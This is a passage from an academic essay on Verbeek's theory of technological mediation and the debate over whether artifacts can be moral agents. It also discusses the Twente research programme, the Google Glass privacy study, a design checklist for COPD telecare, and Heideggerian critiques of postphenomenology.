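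Van de Poel's most useful objection was that the debate rests on a false choice between calling technologies moral agents and calling them morally irrelevant. He quoted the American philosopher Deborah Johnson, who pointed out in 2006 that one can refuse to call computer systems moral agents and still grant them "moral importance". He added that laws and social structures also influence what people do, and that people judge them morally without needing to call them agents. Verbeek did not discuss these examples in his reply. By 2014 he had moved some way toward Johnson's position, writing that the question should now be what role technologies play in morality, rather than whether they can be moral agents as humans are.

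### Ihde's doubts and the break with symmetry

Ihde praised the book but doubted that designers could build morality into things. Because technologies are multistable and don't always turn out as designers intend, he could see nothing simple enough to guide such work, and this "leaves muddling through". He also thought Verbeek came close to believing the promises made for smart environments and persuasive technologies.

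Verbeek wrote that Ihde was "completely right" about unpredictability. He claimed only that industrial designers have methods for making an educated guess about how people will use a product, and that designers who know about mediation have a duty to make one. This concession weakens his answer to Peterson, because a designer who has to guess can give a technology only a rather uncertain intentional future. Designers still have the duty, since a careful guess may prevent harm.

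Ihde had compared his relation to Verbeek to a shaving mirror, in which a man has to learn reversed movements. Verbeek used the same image to distance himself from Latour's symmetrical treatment of humans and things. A mirror image is symmetrical to the original and takes all its main features from it. Verbeek said he sought interaction rather than symmetry. He keeps the distinction between humans and things and rejects only their "radical separation".

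Verbeek also contrasted his view with that of Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who argued in 2004 that some artificial systems are moral agents. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* summarises their test. A system is an agent if it interacts with its environment, changes its own state according to rules, and can change those rules, all at a suitable level of abstraction. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. Verbeek called their article inspiring but thought they were still asking whether artificial agents can have morality too, whereas he wanted to know how morality is distributed over humans and things.

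Floridi and Sanders can distinguish a learning program from a hammer. Arzroomchilar and Novotný object that Verbeek makes no such distinction, and argue that an autonomous car, which has to "decide" what to do in new traffic situations, is closer to human beings than a knife is. This objection is partly unfair, because in 2014 Verbeek distinguished several kinds of technological influence. A sonogram mediates people's intentions. A "persuasive mirror", which shows users how they will look if they keep up their present habits, is designed to induce intentions in them. A brain implant can merge with the person who has it.

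Verbeek's example of a merger is a Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease whose doctors implanted an electrode in his brain. His movements improved greatly, but he began extramarital affairs, spent too much money and was hardly aware that he had changed. When the doctors switched the device off, he became bedridden again. While it was off, he chose to enter a psychiatric hospital, where he could keep it on and be protected from its effects.

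This is Verbeek's best case for hybrid agency, because the patient's intentions are hard to separate from the device's effects. Even so, the patient made the choice, and did so with the device switched off. The case also doesn't help with the autonomous car, since Verbeek sorts technologies by how they affect people's intentions and not by what they can do themselves.

### Neutral tools or moral factors

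Two years before the symposium, Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, reconstructed Verbeek's view as an argument with three premises: artifacts actively shape people's lives, humans and technologies no longer exist separately, and technologies have intentionality. They rejected all three, arguing respectively that the designer is the active party, that a solar-powered satellite could outlast the human race by decades, and that a man-made path through an Alpine valley steers walkers without intending anything.

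Their strongest objection is that explaining how people come to hold a belief does not justify it. An ultrasound picture may lead parents to think of the fetus as a person, but it does not show that the fetus is one. Verbeek can agree if he is speaking only of what the fetus is for its parents. However, he had also written that the scan generates "a new ontological status of the fetus", which is open to the objection.

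Peterson and Spahn defend the Weak Neutrality Thesis, which holds that artifacts are never moral agents and never responsible, but can affect the moral evaluation of an action. Suppose a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase. If the suitcase contains an atomic bomb, ten million people die; if it doesn't, nobody is hurt. "Neutral" is an odd name, since the thesis grants that the presence of the bomb makes a moral difference. The thesis also covers part of the ultrasound case, because the availability of a scan changes what it means to go without one. It explains less about how the picture influences the parents' judgement, which interests Verbeek most.

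Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, gives artifacts a larger role without calling them agents. On the standard view, moral agents can reason about right and wrong, and other people expect them to act well and hold them accountable. People can argue with a reckless driver but not with a speed bump, which they can only build, alter or remove. Brey thinks that using one word for both would hide this difference. He proposes the term "moral factor" for any person, artifact or natural object that helps to determine a moral outcome or influences moral behaviour, though only people bear responsibility. A speed bump is an intentional moral factor in safe driving, and a pothole that happens to slow cars is an accidental one.

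These terms settle much of the 2012 dispute. The Matterhorn can be an accidental moral factor. An ultrasound scanner is an intentional factor when doctors use it to detect disease, and an accidental one to the extent that it changed abortion practices in ways nobody planned. The shooter is the only agent in the shooting, and the gun is a factor. Verbeek could object that Brey treats technologies as influences on a person who is already complete, whereas he thinks they help form that person. This objection has force in the case of the patient with the implant, but less in the case of the parents, because Brey can count the scan's effect on how they see the fetus as an influence on their moral behaviour.

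Arzroomchilar and Novotný entirely reject Verbeek's 2014 clarification. They argue that if humans and artifacts constitute each other, he cannot distinguish human agency from that of artifacts. In response to his binoculars example, they say that only the person looks at the scenery, while the binoculars provide a framework for looking. Their conclusion about mutual constitution goes too far, since things that shape each other can still differ, and Verbeek names differences such as having a mind and being able to take responsibility. But they are right that he takes these differences from the ordinary idea of a person and does not derive them from mediation theory.

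The abstract of Verbeek's later chapter *Postphenomenology and Ethics* (2023) does not contain the word "agency". He writes there that technologies mediate moral actions and decisions, help to shape frameworks of values, and challenge concepts. The ultrasound case supports the claim about actions and decisions whether or not the scanner shares in moral agency.

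## The 2016 research programme and its critics

By 2014, Verbeek and other postphenomenologists had studied ultrasound scans, speed bumps and many other devices, mostly one at a time. Verbeek began a new project that year. According to its summary, the University of Twente's *Theorizing Technological Mediation*, they had treated mediation "in various isolated ways". A study of ultrasound alone cannot show which of its findings also hold for smart glasses. Verbeek wanted a theory that would connect such studies.

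In *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders*, the philosopher Martin Ritter (2024) counts Verbeek's 2016 chapter among the attempts to make case studies less "impressionistic", Mariska Bosschaert and Vincent Blok's word for studies without a clearly defined method. Ritter says the chapter proposes three lines of inquiry, into how technologies shape people's knowledge, morality and metaphysical frameworks. The Twente summary divides the project in the same way and gives the cases.

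### Knowledge, ethics and metaphysics

The project's research on knowledge concerned how imaging technologies reveal the brain and how this affects people's understanding of themselves. A functional MRI scanner registers changes in blood oxygen levels, which researchers turn into coloured patches on a picture of a brain. Someone who sees a patch labelled "fear" may begin to think of fear as an event in a particular place in the head.

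A whole laboratory helps produce such a picture. *The Perspective of the Instruments* (2018), which Verbeek co-wrote, starts from the observation that scientific practices are collective and depend crucially on instruments. 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *Theorizing Technological Mediation* lists Bas de Boer as a doctoral candidate on the project, and he later published a book on the instruments of neuroscience. Rosenberger quotes the book's claim that "reality comes into being in the relations between human beings and technologies", which is again the strong version of mutual constitution.

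The main ethical case was Google Glass, spectacles with a small display and a camera. The project examined how Glass would change public space and people's understanding of each other. For example, someone talking to a wearer might wonder whether the camera was on.

The project's metaphysical question was how brain imaging and reproductive technologies move the boundary between what is given and what people make. Parents once had to accept a child's sex as given. Where a clinic can select embryos by sex, parents can choose it, and declining to choose is also a decision, as is declining an ultrasound scan. The Twente summary describes this boundary as one between fate and responsibility.

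A single technology can involve all three aspects of mediation. Sex selection, for example, moves the boundary and also gives parents knowledge and a moral choice. De Boer and Olya Kudina, another doctoral candidate on the project, later combined knowledge and ethics in a study of machine learning in medical diagnosis. According to Rosenberger, they considered whether doctors might come to favour the kinds of data an algorithm can process, and what medical responsibility means once doctors delegate part of a diagnosis.

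Verbeek said the metaphysical line of research should also "develop a metaphysical framework for understanding the phenomenon of technological mediation itself". Ritter calls this remarkable because in 2005 Verbeek had described his field as the study of "the role played by specific technologies in specific contexts". Studying a single context could not produce a theory of mediation in general.

### Appropriation and the Google Glass study

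The Twente summary also says that it is "time to bring back the human being in the analysis". Postphenomenologists had concentrated on what devices do to people and said less about appropriation, the users' part in mediation. Verbeek planned to study devices' effects and users' appropriation together using conversation analysis, in which sociologists examine, turn by turn, what speakers do with their words.

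The method suits the subject because people work out much of what a new device means by talking about it. "Are you filming me?" can be an accusation, and the wearer's answer helps settle what counts as good manners. Verbeek had suggested in 2013 that researchers use sociology and anthropology to find out how users and designers make technologies morally significant in their "practices and conversations".

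Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, applied this approach to the Collingridge dilemma. People can still change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what its effects will be, and by the time they do, it is hard to change. Mediation theory adds the complication that the technology may meanwhile alter the values by which people judge it. If smart glasses had become common, people might have come to expect less privacy in the street and then judged the glasses harmless by that lower standard.

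Kudina and Verbeek examined online discussions about Google Glass to see what people meant by privacy. They report that people expressed new meanings of privacy, and they call this "morality in the making". They conclude that such discussions allow a modest form of anticipation, because researchers can watch people rethink a value while a technology is still new and don't have to imagine the morality of a distant future.

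Researchers cannot tell from online discussions how common a view is, because people choose whether to join them. Someone who describes privacy in a new way may also not behave any differently. It is also hard to tell a new value from an old one that nobody had needed to put into words. A woman who objects to a stranger's camera glasses may always have thought that strangers should not film her. To show that Glass changed her idea of privacy, researchers would need to know what she thought before she heard of it, and to separate its influence from that of camera phones and social media.

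Google stopped selling the device to consumers in January 2015, about six months into Verbeek's project, which left little chance to see what would have happened to these meanings in everyday use. A study of this kind also cannot establish whether a change in the value of privacy is good. In the book *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology* (2023), Kudina returned to how people make moral sense of technologies.

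### A tool for designers

Verbeek had already offered designers a practical method in his 2013 chapter "Technology Design as Experimental Ethics", where he also explained accompaniment. The method is a checklist for imagining a product's effects before anyone uses it. Designers use it to consider where an influence applies, what type it is and which part of life it affects.

For the point of application he adapts a scheme by Steven Dorrestijn, who divides the space around a person into four:

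- "To the hand" are physical influences, such as a turnstile that makes passengers buy a ticket.
- "Before the eye" are cognitive ones, such as an energy meter that persuades people to switch off their appliances.
- "Behind the back" are contextual ones. Good public transport affects whether people drive to work, and spectacles helped the printing press to succeed because many people could not have read without them.
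- "Above the head" is the influence of technology in general, the subject of utopian and gloomy theories. Verbeek leaves this out because designers only ever design particular technologies.

He took the four types from Tromp and colleagues: coercive, persuasive, seductive and decisive. The domain is an individual's experience or actions, or a group's practices or ways of interpreting the world. Any point of application can go with any type and any domain, which gives 48 combinations.

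Verbeek's example is a telecare system for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which reduces the capacity of the lungs. Patients need enough exercise to slow the disease but must not overtax themselves. Sensors on the body record their activity and condition, and a website gives them advice. Verbeek describes several likely effects without assigning each to his categories. One way to do so is this:

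| Effect | Point of application | Type | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The website advises patients how much to exercise | Cognitive | Persuasive | Individual actions |
| Constant monitoring leads patients to see their lives in medical terms | Cognitive | Seductive | Individual experience |
| Patients become more responsible when treatment goes wrong | Contextual | Decisive | Social frameworks of interpretation |
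| Nurses talk less with patients and spend more time on the system | Contextual | Decisive | Social practices |

Verbeek then asks designers to assess what they have found by weighing the intended and unintended effects, the type of influence and the eventual outcomes. The type matters because many people would object more to smells that secretly encourage shoppers to overspend than to a hidden influence that slows drivers down. Outcomes can be surprising. For example, a speed bump may attract skateboarders.

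The last step is to change the design. Verbeek suggests that the telecare system could prevent patients from checking their condition more than twice a day, so that illness does not take over their lives. Its protocols could also require regular visits to a nurse or doctor.

The checklist helps designers notice effects, but it does not specify how much each should count. A limit of two checks a day may spare one patient needless worry and deny another a reading she wants. Verbeek says patients should be free to ignore or modify the system's advice, but they could not ignore this limit.

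The same difficulty affects his criticism of Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who defend "nudges" (small changes to people's surroundings that steer their choices) as long as people can opt out. Verbeek objects that this treats technological influence as something people can simply opt out of. He would rather have users learn what technologies do to them and shape their lives accordingly. He is right that nobody can opt out of all mediation, but the patient who wants a third reading would still benefit from being able to opt out of this particular limit.

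### The Heideggerian objection

Verbeek's Heideggerian critics want to bring back the question of technology in general, which he left out of the checklist. Heidegger held that in the modern age everything appears to people in advance as a resource. A forest appears as firewood, a river as a source of power, and the world as a "gigantic gasoline station". He called this Enframing. Ihde answered that technologies are too varied for one description, and gave musical instruments as a counterexample. Verbeek thought Heidegger had failed to engage with specific technologies.

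In *Phenomenology and the Empirical Turn*, Zwier, Blok and Lemmens (2016) say they think both replies miss the point. They read Enframing as a way things appear to people, including philosophers, and not as a general description of devices. They argue that Ihde and Verbeek are subject to it themselves.

Their argument starts from the claim that postphenomenology gives a more adequate account of technologies than Heidegger did. To make this claim, a researcher has to treat human-technology relations as objects and try to describe them correctly, much as a geneticist does with a genome. Heidegger called this the theoretical attitude. He thought phenomenologists should instead ask how anything comes to appear as an object at all.

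Zwier, Blok and Lemmens then ask what makes the postphenomenological account more adequate. They conclude that the standard must be usefulness, since Ihde denies that technology has an essence for the account to capture, and Verbeek also rules out an appeal to fixed structures of human thought. Ihde had complained that Heidegger's analysis "has no utility", and Verbeek says he looks for concepts that make visible as many aspects of reality as possible. The three critics argue that a theory that people value for its use already belongs to Enframing.

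Zwier, Blok and Lemmens are right to ask for the standard, but postphenomenologists have another answer. One account can be better than another because it explains cases that the other leaves out, which requires no essence. The step from usefulness to Enframing is also doubtful, because a concept that helps a woman notice how a scan affects her is useful in a different way from a dammed river. Zwier, Blok and Lemmens say in a note that Heidegger meant more by Enframing than utility, including calculability and a will to power. They add that they do not mean the diagnosis as a reproach, and call the results of postphenomenology original and valuable.

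They also suggest that Verbeek's programme could include the question of whether an artifact can change how reality as a whole appears to people. Their example is the camera obscura, a dark chamber in which light from a small hole projects an image of the scene outside. They wonder how it relates to the idea, familiar from Descartes, of physical reality as pure extension in space. They say postphenomenologists do not ask such questions, but Verbeek's metaphysical line of inquiry, which he published the same year, allows for them.

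### Choosing cases and looking beyond use

Ritter agrees with Verbeek that the field needs a general theory, but he doubts that anyone can build one by studying users. Postphenomenologists do not define technology, so he asks how they decide which technologies to study. The newest ones may not be the most important. Researchers cannot know which have changed experience most until they have studied them, and people disagree about what society needs.

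Verbeek's choice of cases illustrates the problem. The Twente summary says that imaging and reproductive technologies involve "crucial" epistemological, ethical and metaphysical elements, but one would expect the research to establish this. Scholars in most fields have to begin with a promising guess, so choosing cases this way does little harm unless they generalise from the results.

Ritter's objection to studying use is more serious. Aeroplanes affect even people who are not flying, because those people experience the world as something they could travel across. Case studies also tend to pair one person with one device, although people belong to societies and devices to larger systems. Ritter wants researchers to study what is digital about digital technology as well as how someone handles a smartphone. The Google Glass study partly avoids this criticism, since people could discuss the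 device without having worn it.

Ritter also notices that in postphenomenologists' diagrams the arrows run from the human toward the world and never back. Dmytro Mykhailov and Nicola Liberati, a postdoctoral researcher on Verbeek's project, tried to correct this bias in 2023. They argued that technologies have an "inner passive activity", for instance when they interact with other objects without anyone being aware of it. Ritter welcomes this but does not think it explains mediation, because what a device does by itself is different from how it changes a person's relation to the world.

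By then, Verbeek had moved somewhat closer to Ritter's position. In *Technological Environmentality* (2019), he and his co-authors Ciano Aydin and Margoth González Woge describe technology as a "mediating milieu", surroundings in which people live rather than a tool they pick up. Ritter cites the article to support his view that people are already part of technology. The idea of a milieu fits sensors built into a hospital ward better than the example of the hammer does. It also makes it more necessary to define technology, since people's surroundings contain much that is not technological.

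### Is mediation theory still about means?

*Beyond the means* (2025), an article in Radboud University's repository, returns to Heidegger with a different criticism. Ihde and Verbeek oppose instrumentalism, the view that technologies are neutral means to ends that people choose. According to the article, their rejection of Heidegger's "essence of modern technology" undermines their own normative aims, and their idea of mediation keeps instrumentalism appealing instead of offering an alternative.

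The charge fits the design checklist fairly well. A designer who limits patients to two checks a day has chosen less medicalised lives as an end and uses the system as a means to it. The charge fits Kudina and Verbeek's Google Glass study less well, because they were interested in how a technology changes the values by which people choose their ends. An instrumentalist who thinks technologies are neutral cannot account for such a change.

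Rosenberger answers critics who find postphenomenology incomplete by saying that many of its practitioners never considered it a "theory of everything". Many of them already borrow from other theories, so he suspects that they differ from some of the outside critics mainly in style.

He also has an answer to Ritter's question of how anyone can generalise about technologies that have no fixed use. Rosenberger calls the prevailing use a "dominant stability". People can sit or sleep on a public bench, but armrests or dividers prevent them from sleeping there. One can therefore generalise about benches without claiming that they have an essence, and then ask who benefits when one use dominates.

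Rosenberger's advice to borrow from other theories helps with benches, but it is less ambitious than what Verbeek proposed. Verbeek said in 2016 that the field should develop a metaphysical framework for mediation itself, and a researcher can describe a bench well without one. Ritter wanted to know what makes something a technology and how to recognise the cases that matter. He was not asking for a theory of everything, but Rosenberger's advice still leaves both questions open.
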